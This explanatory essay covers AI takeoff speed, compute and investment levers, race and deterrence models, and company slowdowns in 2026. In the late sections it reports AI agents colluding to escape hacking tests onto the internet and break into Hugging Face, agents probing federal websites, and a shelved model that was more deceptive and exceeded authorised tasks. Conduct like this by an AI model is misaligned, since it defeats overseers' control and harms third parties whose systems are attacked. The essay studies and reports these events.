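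Others fall between these positions. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration keeps compounding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. He also reports that Christiano, who long argued for gradual takeoff, now expects very rapid progress very soon.

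### Forecasts that don't use a takeoff model

Expert surveys are mostly about when AI will reach some level rather than how long takeoff will last, and the wording of the questions can change the answer by decades. In a 2023 survey described by the AI Futures Project, AI academics gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task without help, and 2116 for the full automation of all human occupations. Few respondents would have meant the 69-year gap as a forecast of takeoff length, and most probably hadn't compared the two questions.

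The record since then also suggests that experts' dates were too late. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of progress. The general public and superforecasters, who have excellent records of predicting world events, underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and Todd found that what they predicted for the next six months usually happened within 6 to 18 months.

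Forecasters who follow AI closely have been moving their dates earlier. Nextgov/FCW reported in November 2026 that Sentinel, a forecasting group, had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. But people can underestimate progress before full automation and still overestimate how much it would accelerate afterwards, so these revisions are weak evidence about the length of the final stretch.

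### Which results depend on which inputs

In each model, fully automating AI research brings at least a one-off speed-up. Forethought's *Speed-up calculator* covers the case in which there is no software intelligence explosion and the supply of chips keeps growing at its usual rate. Davidson estimates that progress in that case would be two to three times as fast as it is now. Neither group's main forecast supports a takeoff lasting days. The fastest simulations of the AI Futures Model take months to get from the superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence, and Forethought describes its forecast as more conservative than Bostrom's.

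Whether takeoff lasts one year or ten depends on much less certain inputs. In Forethought's model, the initial speed-up largely determines how much progress fits into the first year. In the AI Futures Model, once coding is automated, the most important input is how fast research taste improves. Both models also assume that more effective compute will keep bringing similar gains in ability. Tadepalli's main objection is that this may not hold outside AI research.

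The forecasts also leave out decisions to slow down. Forethought assumes that a company never pauses to understand what its AI has done, check that it is safe or assess the legal risks. Since August 2026, the AI Futures Project's forecasts have also assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically possible. If the forecast is a six-month takeoff, but the company stops for two months to test each of three new AI systems along the way, takeoff lasts a year.

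## How money, chips and governments could add speed

Most takeoff forecasts hold the stock of chips fixed or let it grow at its usual rate. But investors may spend far more once superintelligence looks close, and a company or government could move existing chips into AI research. In Bostrom's formula, either change would raise optimisation power, even if AI did none of the extra work.

### Whether effort would surge near the end

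*Superintelligence 6* summarises Bostrom's argument that an AI that reaches human level will attract a surge of interest and investment, so effort will rise even before the AI contributes much to its own improvement. Davidson's *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff* (2023) shows how much room spending had to grow. AI that could readily do 20% of cognitive tasks might add about $10 trillion a year to world output. At the time, the world was spending only about $20 billion a year on AI software research and $100 billion on hardware research.

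The counter-argument is that investors who expect AI to succeed will already have spent the money. Data centres take so long to build that investors who think AI will be worth trillions in 2028 have to pay for them in 2026. Spending then rises gradually for years, which leaves little room for a surge at the end. Recent figures fit this account fairly well. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that capital spending by the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in 2023, as Epoch had projected.

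Investors could still be holding back much more money than they have spent on AI. *GATE* (2025) is an economic model in which investment responds to AI progress, with extra costs for building up computing power quickly. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the best level of AI investment for 2025 in GATE's simulations is $25 trillion, roughly a fifth of world output. Nobody could have turned that much money into working chips in a year, but the figure suggests how far spending could rise if investors became as confident as the model assumes. Wachter and Wachter quote a lower forecast from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who expects the industry to spend "multiple trillions a year by 2028 or 2029" on infrastructure.

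More money doesn't always bring faster progress, though. The reading-group guide compares funding for renewable energy with several measures of how the technology improved. Funding in rich countries rose steeply around 1980, after an oil crisis, but the trends in those measures hardly changed. This was a quick check of one field, and funding may take many years to show results. Davidson gives two reasons to expect a delay in AI too. New researchers can need years of training before they contribute, and the supply chain for chips is too complex to expand quickly. AI systems that do research would remove the first problem but make the second worse, since they need chips to run on.

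### Spending in 2026 and the fall in AI shares

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon planned about $220 billion of capital spending for the year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. The total is up to $740 billion, compared with about $410 billion in 2025. Some of it pays for things other than AI, such as Amazon's warehouses. Even so, Chan and colleagues note that AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of the American economy, than the Manhattan Project and the Apollo programme combined.

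Commitments for later years are even larger. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle had committed more than $3 trillion in future spending, according to a Bloomberg count from late October reported by The Next Web. The total includes leases lasting up to 30 years and some unrelated items, so it is a poor guide to spending in any single year.

Investors became more nervous in the autumn. On 5 November, the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5%, and 24/7 Wall St. reported that an index of chip companies had lost a quarter of its value over October and November. According to Reuters, investors were worried about financing, the returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow data centre construction. Because of the building boom, Alphabet and Meta were already spending more cash than their businesses brought in.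 Anthropic has disclosed about $895 billion of future spending commitments. At its third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, the company would need about 13 years to take in that much.

Before the fall in share prices, Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) used Anthropic as a test case and concluded that financing was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. The Information described capital as the main bottleneck, based partly on a discussion with executives from Nebius, CoreWeave and Lambda. These companies rent out AI chips and must first raise the money to buy them, so a shortage of capital would probably affect them before Amazon or Microsoft.

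The current growth in AI developers' computing power will be hard to sustain whatever happens to share prices. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total capital spending on AI at nearly $1 trillion a year, almost 1% of world output. The leading developers have been growing their computing power about fourfold a year, partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips. Once they can't increase that share any further, fourfold growth would require the industry to more than double its spending every year. Epoch thinks this would be possible only if AI were already making the economy grow dramatically faster.

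A shortage of financing would slow a takeoff most if it lasted several years. Companies have probably already paid for, or borrowed against, much of the data centre capacity that will open in the next twelve months, so a short final stretch could end before cancelled projects slowed it. A crash could help a company or government that still had cash, because struggling owners would sell or rent out their chips more cheaply.

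### How quickly each lever works

Money speeds up research only after it has been turned into working chips. A company can get more chips for its research by diverting those that serve its customers, which takes weeks, by getting them from other companies, by building data centres, or by building chip factories, which takes years.

To compare these levers, suppose a company's effective compute normally doubles four times a year, twice from more chips and twice from better software. Also suppose that software progress depends equally on labour and experiment compute, with an elasticity of 1, as Cotra assumed. The table shows how many months of normal progress the company would make in the final twelve months if it used each lever at the start.

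| Lever | Delay | Research chips compared with the usual trend | Normal progress in 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving chips from customers to research | Weeks | 2 times | 17 months |
| Gathering chips from other companies | Months | 4 times, after four months | 22 months |
| Building data centres | About two years | 1.27 times, if planned sites open three months early | 14 months |
| Building chip factories | Longer | No change | 12 months |

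The first row assumes that the company has 900,000 chips and raises the share used for research from one third to two thirds. Research goes from 300,000 chips to 600,000, and customers are left with 300,000. If the company divides its research chips as before, the next training run gets twice the computing power, which adds one doubling of effective compute. Experiment compute also doubles, which makes software progress about 1.4 (√2) times as fast, so software contributes 2.8 doublings instead of 2. With the usual two doublings from new chips, the total is about 5.8, which would normally take 17 months.

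If more computing power for experiments doesn't help, or if useful experiments have to grow as fast as training runs, software progress stays the same and the company makes 15 months of progress in the year. If AI does all the research, the extra chips can also run twice as many AI researchers. Software progress could then double, and the company would make up to 21 months of progress.

A company can move chips from serving customers to research, but it can make that gain only once. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's computing power in 2025 was split about evenly between research and customers, so moving all of it to research would have roughly doubled the research share. A company also can't redirect every chip that runs its models, because developers may have no control over the chips that cloud partners such as Amazon and Microsoft use to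 run those models, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* notes.

Customers would notice if a company moved chips from serving them to research. Anthropic couldn't keep up with demand in spring 2026 even with its usual division of chips, and Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) described paying users running into usage limits and outages. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* mentions some ways to serve people with fewer chips, such as limiting heavy users and making default models smaller. But if revenue fell by half along with the chips serving customers, the company would find it harder to pay for new ones. Moving chips to research therefore makes most sense for a company that expects to reach the decisive threshold soon.

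### Taking over chips that already exist

Many of the world's AI chips are still outside the leading companies. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied developers together probably used less than half. Other companies use the rest for tasks such as recommending videos, generating images and running smaller language models.

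Deals between companies can move a lot of this capacity quickly. In 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone holds the equivalent of about 300,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about a quarter of what Epoch AI thinks Anthropic was using at the end of 2025. A one-off increase of that size adds about a third of a doubling to the computing power for the next training run, or one month of normal progress.

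A government could gather far more computing power by putting the leading developers' chips under one organisation. By Epoch's estimates, the five largest developers together used the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, which was 3.5 times as many as OpenAI and five times as many as Anthropic. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) similarly estimates that consolidation would give the largest project four to five times the computing power, so training runs would reach a given size about a year earlier. The gain would be less than a full year of AI progress, because much of each year's progress usually comes from better software. The table's higher figure comes from also using the additional chips for experiments.

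Gathering chips makes one project faster without increasing the world's supply. If several companies try it at once, they mostly bid up the price. Epoch AI reports that the hourly rental price of AI chips rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May, and suggests Anthropic and OpenAI as the most likely cause. Davidson found in 2023 that taking a larger fraction of the world's chips plays a central role in takeoffs lasting less than a year. So there is less room for a surge if the leading companies already have most of the chips when the final stretch begins. In Epoch's illustration, two companies start with 20% of the world's computing power and grow theirs a third faster than the world total. They have about 80% within five years.

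### Building data centres and chip factories

An AI data centre takes about two years to build on average, according to Cahn's *AI in 2026*, an investor's forecast from December 2025. A company that starts one at the beginning of a one-year final stretch will usually finish too late. xAI built its original Colossus cluster in just over four months, but Berg and Ho say even 16 months would usually be very impressive for a similar project. A fast builder also needs electricity, and power plants of more than 3 gigawatts have historically taken around five years to build.

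Extra money could help more by speeding up sites already under construction. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that computing capacity has recently grown 2.6-fold a year. If every planned site opened three months early, capacity would be about 27% higher at any given time, which would add about two months of progress over the year. Opening that many sites early would be difficult, because a single late component can delay a whole building. Cahn mentions generators, cooling units and skilled labour as likely shortages.

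New chip factories take years to build, so one started during a one-year final stretch would produce no chips before the year ended. Buyers also can't force manufacturers to expand. Cahn points out that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced chips, had increased its revenue by 50% since 2022 but its capital spending by only 10%. Manufacturers have reason to be cautious, because they would be left with idle factories if demand for AI fell.

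Over a longer period, chip factories matter a lot, as the gap between China and the United States shows. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes one of China's largest AI data centres, a site in Inner Mongolia that holds the equivalent of about 81,000 H100s. In a separate analysis in November 2026, Epoch estimated that this was about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia.

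The gap between the largest sites may well grow. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will have about 1.7 times its current capacity by early 2028, but it finds that the record for the largest data centre has been doubling every seven months. However, comparing single sites doesn't measure each country's total capacity, and a developer can spread its work across several data centres. Smuggling wouldn't close the gap in chip production. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as China could supply in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

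### Feedback loops through hardware

AI could eventually shorten these delays by doing the hardware work itself. According to Forethought, this could create two distinct feedback loops that keep AI progress accelerating even if better software alone couldn't.

In the chip technology loop, AI takes over the research and design work at companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, which makes the machines that print advanced chips. Existing factories then produce better chips, which run more and better AI researchers. Each round takes many months, because manufacturers have to add the new technology to their factories and print a useful number of chips. The delay depends on the kind of improvement. A factory can often start printing a new Nvidia design immediately, but a better ASML machine has to be built and installed first.

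In the chip production loop, AI and robots do all the work of mining raw materials and building and running the factories. This produces more chips rather than better ones, and each round takes years because it includes building new factories.

| Loop | Delay | Chance that it accelerates by itself | Further growth in effective compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | Months, less for improvements to an existing model | about 50% | about 10^12 times |
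| Chip technology | Many months | about 65% | about 10^6 times |
| Chip production | Years | about 80% | about 10^5 times, using energy collected on Earth |

Forethought describes all these numbers as very rough, and the probabilities leave out obstacles such as regulation and war. The slower loops are more likely to accelerate because their returns look better. Hardware research has had a much higher r than software research, although the figure for research labour alone would be lower. The case for chip production is simpler. Doubling the number of robots doubles how many new robots they can build, as long as they don't run short of raw materials. Capturing all of the sun's energy from space would allow production to grow another 10^9-fold.

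These limits are so distant that the delays matter more to takeoff speed. If robot-run factories doubled the number of chips every year, a 100,000-fold increase would take nearly 17 years. If they doubled it every month, it would take nearly 17 months. Forethought thinks very short doubling times are conceivable because fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days. But chips, unlike flies, require factories that cost billions of dollars, and nobody has shown that machines could double the number of chips nearly as quickly.

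Companies will probably automate chip design after software research, because much of the knowledge passes from experienced engineers to younger ones without being written down, and testing new hardware takes physical experiments. Physical production should come last, because it also needs advanced robots. Within a one-year final stretch, the chip technology loop might complete one round, and the production loop probably wouldn't complete any. Both loops matter more if software progress stalls. In one of Forethought's scenarios, software becomes about a thousand times as efficient and then slows, and AI progress accelerates again only after AI has transformed the chip industry.

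### A government crash programme

The usual model for a crash programme is the Manhattan Project. The US Army set it up in August 1942 and tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, just under three years later. The project cost about $2 billion at the time and employed roughly 125,000 people at its peak. Turnover was high, so several times that number worked on it at some point. Most of the money paid for the plants at Oak Ridge and Hanford that produced uranium and plutonium. Only about 4% went to Los Alamos, where scientists designed the bomb.

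The whole project cost somewhat more than $30 billion in today's dollars. But the economy was much smaller then, and Berg and Ho calculate that the peak year took 0.4% of American output, a share that would now be about $122 billion. The second figure is a better guide to how much a determined government might spend.

In November 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China made its top recommendation a "Manhattan Project-like" effort to build human-level AI. "The Project", a chapter of *Situational Awareness* by former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted that around 2026 or 2027 officials would begin asking whether they needed such an effort.

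Berg and Ho estimated in July 2025 what such a project could achieve. They assumed that the government would start it, take over private companies' AI resources and spend the same share of the economy as the Manhattan or Apollo programme did at its peak. At Apollo's share, 0.8%, the project would spend $244 billion a year. After three years, it could do a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10^29 calculations. A second method, based on Nvidia's expected sales, gave about 3 × 10^29.

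They estimated that the project could complete a training run of 2 × 10^29 calculations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times as large as GPT-4's and two years ahead of the previous trend. The run would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could use the Defense Production Act to give the project first claim on the power from gas plants already due to open in 2027.

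Together, the four largest private spenders plan to spend about three times as much in 2026 as the $244 billion a year that Berg and Ho assumed. A government programme starting now would therefore add less speed through its budget than through its power to combine the companies' chips and give data centres priority for electricity.

The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is much less ambitious, although the order compares it to the Manhattan Project in urgency and ambition. The order instructs the Department of Energy to connect its supercomputers, scientific data and laboratories in one platform, where AI can help with research in fields such as fusion, biotechnology and new materials. The department signed agreements with 24 organisations that December, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The order doesn't take over any company's chips,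 and the mission's funding depends on Congress. Because the mission applies AI to science, it might speed up chip technology a little, but it isn't an attempt to build superintelligence.

A full crash programme would also bring dangers, including a race between states, and wartime secrecy could slow the researchers down. Even without those problems, it couldn't speed up everything. Berg and Ho warn that developers have to work up to a much larger training run through a series of smaller ones, and that this may partly explain why GPT-4.5 took longer than expected. A government can pay for many such tests at once, but later tests would still have to wait for results from earlier ones. It also can't order TSMC's factories in Taiwan to expand, and a war over the island could cut off the chips just as the programme needed them.

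The programme itself would take time to organise. Albert Einstein signed his letter warning President Roosevelt about atomic bombs in August 1939, three years before the Army set up the Manhattan Project. An AI programme could start faster because the companies and data centres already exist, but officials would still have to agree on legal powers, compensation and who was in charge. If talks began only after a one-year final stretch had started, they could take much of that year.

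## How urgency and competition shape the final stretch

People who believe the decisive threshold is near may hurry to reach it before their rivals because of the advantage a lead would give them, or slow down because they fear losing control of what they build. Lifland and colleagues came to the second view from their own forecast for 2027, and called for an industry-wide pause followed by an international agreement.

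### What a six-month lead would bring

If a company reaches the decisive threshold six months before its closest rival and then progresses ten times as fast as before, it will have made what used to be five years of progress by the time the rival gets there. At twice the old pace, which is METR's estimate for Anthropic in October 2026, the same lead would amount to only one year of progress.

Forethought's simulation implies a roughly 20% to 40% chance that five years of progress would happen in six months, a tenfold pace.

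A rival that is six months behind and follows the same path at the same speed will reach the leader's present level in six months. The leader therefore has about that long to turn its better AI into power over the rival, or to stop the rival from catching up.

The lead becomes a decisive strategic advantage only if the acceleration lasts for most of those six months while the rival stays slow. The AI has to produce something that can overcome opponents, such as a way to disable their weapons or communications. The leader then has to build it, deploy it and be willing to use it before the gap closes.

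A rival can limit how far the leader pulls ahead by accelerating too. Suppose the rival is six months from the threshold at the old pace, but works three times as fast because it can rent AI models nearly as good as the leader's. It reaches the threshold in two months, by which time the leader has made 20 months of progress at the old pace, instead of the five years it would have made in six months. Theft could close the gap even faster. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the method for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself.

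Slow deployment is another obstacle. An AI might design a missile defence system in a week, but building the factories and interceptors could still take years. Against an opponent with nuclear weapons, a country would also have to be confident that the system would stop almost every missile, without being able to test it in a real war. But cyberattacks and persuasion don't need factories. Chan and colleagues warn that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers, which might give a small group power inside its own country.

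They also suggest that a balance of power could survive if AI technology spreads to other countries and companies, and that AI that helps defenders more than attackers could even make relations between states more stable. A six-month lead is therefore most dangerous if takeoff is fast and software alone can overpower an opponent.

### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

A company that expects the winner to take everything has a reason to skip precautions that slow it down. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) calculates how much safety rational teams would give up to win. In its model, n teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins.

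The winner's AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Each team's payoff is:

- 1 if it wins and its AI is safe
- 1 − e if another team wins and that team's AI is safe
- 0 if the winner's AI causes a disaster

Here, e is a team's enmity towards its rivals. At 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and at 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The parameter µ measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 2, a team that drops all precautions makes up half the difference between the weakest and strongest possible teams.

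Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the point at which no team can do better by changing only its own choice. If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, each team chooses:

s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams, an enmity of 1 and µ at 2, each team's safety level is 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60%. If one team cuts its safety by 0.01, its chance of winning rises by 0.005. Winning rather than losing is worth 0.4 to the team, so the higher chance of winning is worth 0.002. But the team already had a one-in-five chance of winning, and in that case the extra risk lowers its expected payoff by 0.01, which is an average loss of 0.002. The gain and loss cancel out, so the team has no reason to change its safety level.

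If each team knows only its own capability, less capable teams take bigger risks, and the most capable team still wins. If every team knows every capability, the winner's safety level equals its capability lead over the second team divided by e, again capped at 1. If the winner were any more cautious, the second team would be tempted to overtake it by taking more risk. The values in the table come from the model's formulas with µ set to 2.

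| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any capability | Risk if each team knows its own | Risk if every team knows them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Less enmity always lowers the risk, and so does a higher µ, because skipping precautions then gains a team less. Having fewer teams usually helps too, except when teams know only their own capability and µ is high. For example, with µ at 4 and enmity at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7% to 4.0%. Only weak teams skip precautions in this case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

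Surprisingly, information about capability makes the race more dangerous. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks, and a leader that knows its rival is close will be less cautious. Teams that don't know any team's capability, including their own, have neither reason to take extra risks. But knowing every team's capability can be safer than knowing only one's own. With two teams and both µ and enmity at 0.5, the risk is 78% if each team knows only its own capability and 67% if both teams know both capabilities.

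In 2013, Armstrong and colleagues thought real AI teams were close to complete ignorance, because nobody knew how hard the problem was or which approach would work. Companies now publish test scores and can try each other's products, so they are closer to full information. This doesn't mean they should hide their progress, because teams in the model can't make agreements, whereas real companies could, and would need information about each other to check that everyone was keeping to an agreement. Armstrong and colleagues accept that secrecy can hinder trust.

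The model also assumes that safety only slows a team down, but some precautions make a product more useful. Few customers would let an AI agent work alone if it might delete their files. The teams in the model know exactly how much risk they are taking, while a real company could cause a disaster because it wrongly believed its AI was safe.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, believes competition can raise safety standards. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them to join. He says those companies almost always became more interested in those practices after hearing this from a few people. The evidence is his own account of recruitment, and he agrees that commercial pressure to lower standards is also very real.

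Belief in a decisive strategic advantage would work against this. A team will mind losing much more if it expects the winner to dominate it, which counts as higher enmity in the model. Expecting a fast takeoff could therefore make the race more dangerous even if takeoff turns out to be slow.

### Deterrence between states

A state has even more to lose than a company, because a rival with a decisive advantage could threaten its independence. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that a state that saw a rival close to dominance would have a strong reason to sabotage the rival's AI project rather than wait.

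"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a standoff in which any state that tries to dominate through AI can expect rivals to sabotage its projects. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Sabotage could start with hidden cyberattacks that spoil training runs, and escalate to open cyberattacks or the bombing of data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain by trying to reach superintelligence alone. The paper recommends making the steps of escalation clear in advance and building data centres away from cities, which would reduce the danger of a wider war.

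If deterrence worked, it would lengthen the final stretch, because a government would have to move slowly enough to reassure its rivals. But deterrence depends on the rivals noticing in time, and it is much harder to tell when an AI project has become threatening enough to attack than to recognise a nuclear strike. A software intelligence explosion would need no new buildings, and in a takeoff lasting weeks, governments would have very little time to detect it, agree on what it meant and act.

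The threat of sabotage could also speed up the race. A government that expects an attack has a reason to spread its project over many sites and finish before the attack comes. Supporters of deterrence can answer that large data centres are hard to hide and take about two years to replace, so even partly successful sabotage could erase a leader's whole lead. Deterrence therefore looks more workable if takeoff lasts a year or more and depends on a few enormous sites.

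### The argument that a national race defeats itself

Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that the reasons for a national race are also reasons not to start one. A country would race because it expected superintelligence to bring overwhelming power. But rivals would then have a reason to go to war to stop the project, and the AI might be too powerful for its makers to control. Even if the country won safely, the people in charge of the AI could override its democratic institutions.

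Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if it could be sure that the other would too. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, each side does better by racing whatever the other does.

Whether governments face a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma depends on how dangerous the race is. Suppose a government values sole control of superintelligence at 1, a lasting agreement at 0.7 and a catastrophe at 0, and would race if its rival did. If the rival holds back, racing is better only if the chance of winning without a catastrophe is above 70%. A government that puts this chance at 90% is in a prisoner's dilemma, and one that puts it at 50% is in a trust dilemma. Two governments with the same view of what superintelligence could do could therefore disagree about whether to race.

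A government can also accept the whole argument and race anyway because it can't check what its rival is doing. *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's case for a government project, argues that a lead of a year or two would leave much more room to deal with safety problems than a lead of a month or two. That is a good reason to want a large lead, but racing may not produce one, since the rival will probably speed up in response.

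Amodei opposes a pause partly because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He still wants the United States to work with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls on chips. He also welcomes White House steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could prevent an accident from being mistaken for an attack, but it wouldn't show whether either side was keeping to a limit on AI development.

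### Asking for more time

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, a statement warning that automated research could accelerate progress beyond human control. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development.

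In the statement, the signatories asked only for a way to coordinate a slowdown later, not for an immediate one, as Mowshowitz stresses in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*. They thought no company or country could easily slow down alone, a situation that Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares to the prisoner's dilemma. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said his company had helped shape the wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

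Some outside experts are more cautious about the reason for urgency. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues agree that the evidence supports rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but they are less sure how much automation would speed up AI progress.

In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other was an incident in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents, which were supposed to take hacking tests separately, worked together to get onto the internet and break into the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable group could take over computers across the whole internet.

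He thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling powerful ones. Current models are capable enough for that, so he expected an extra year or two of alignment research to greatly reduce the danger.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

In November, Amodei proposed legally requiring companies that train a significantly more capable model to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to make future frontier models more capable. Under the proposal, a government agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

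The rule would set a minimum generation time, which is the length of each round of AI improvement. A 60-day wait allows at most six rounds a year, and a 90-day wait allows four. If each round doubled software efficiency, efficiency could rise at most 64-fold or 16-fold in a year, respectively. A 14-day wait would allow 26 rounds and a 67-million-fold rise, so training time would limit progress long before the waiting period did.

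The delay would be shorter than the wait, because the company could continue its research with older models. If it works half as fast with the old model as it would with the new one, a 60-day wait sets it back only 30 days. The rule would slow progress most when each new model was far better than the last, which is also when a runaway loop would be most likely. But the rule wouldn't limit how much a company could gain in one round, and companies might argue that a series of small improvements never produced a "significantly" better model.

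Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait for itself, which the mathematician Olle Häggström calls hopelessly inadequate. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude would bring AI to the point where nobody could stop it. Under that assumption, six 14-day waits would add at most 84 days, and Amodei's proposed law would add 12 to 18 months.

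Häggström thinks a company that might destroy the world should stop regardless of what its competitors do. This position is called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Scott Alexander argued against it in November, while Mowshowitz and Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, defended it.

If the leading company stops on its own, it can't directly delay AI progress by much more than its lead. If a leader six months ahead stops for good, the next company reaches the same level six months after the leader would have. The delay could be longer if competitors had relied on the leader's discoveries, or if its decision persuaded them or a government to stop as well. It could be shorter if the leader's researchers left to work for a competitor.

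### Regulatory capture and antitrust

Some critics think companies support these rules because the rules would help them. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a chilly response outside Anthropic to Amodei's proposals. Sceptics quoted in *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) had also suspected a business strategy when Anthropic called in June for companies to prepare a coordinated slowdown.

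The charge fits some parts of the plan better than others. A large company could afford risk assessments and outside evaluators more easily than a small one. But the waiting period would mainly restrict the companies with the most capable models, including Anthropic, and would give the companies behind them time to catch up. A rule can benefit a company and still be worth having, so the company's motives don't show whether the waiting period would work.

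Companies that agree to slow down may also have problems with competition law, which limits agreements between rivals. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that public support for a slowdown from the companies' leaders amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one.

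An antitrust exemption could also protect agreements that had little to do with safety. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about this in November, most opposed a formal exemption but wanted guidance from regulators. A law requiring every company to wait would avoid much of the antitrust problem, because the companies wouldn't have to agree among themselves.

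### How much companies have slowed down

OpenAI has stopped training more than once. In August, it paused some training (ABC News, *OpenAI pauses some AI training after autonomous cyberattack*, 2026). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the attack on Hugging Face and early signs that an upcoming model, Astra, might have reached the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

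OpenAI paused again in September, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. According to AsiaOne's *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (2026), the decision came hours after the company disclosed that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites over the summer. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* later dated the pause from 20 September to 1 October.

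That September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because it fell short in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal said the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to authorised tasks. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

Anthropic's largest delay was to the next model's pre-training, the main stage of training. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company moved the start from November to January to improve its safeguards, and would wait longer if they still weren't good enough.

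| Company | What it delayed | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Some reinforcement learning | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Training and evaluation of its most capable models | 11 days |
| OpenAI | Release of an improved Astra model | About a month |
| Anthropic | Pre-training of its next model | At least six weeks |
| Anthropic | Use of each new frontier model to improve later ones | 14 days per model |

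These delays hurt the companies, but probably only modestly. OpenAI still had an earlier Astra model to sell when it shelved GPT-6.1. It was also short of computing power in September, and Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan. Pausing training may have freed some chips for customers. Anthropic can continue research with its existing models while it waits to train the next one.

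Investors don't seem to have punished Anthropic for the delays either. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company's shares were up about 8% in early trading on the day it announced the waiting period and the training delay, though share prices move for many reasons.

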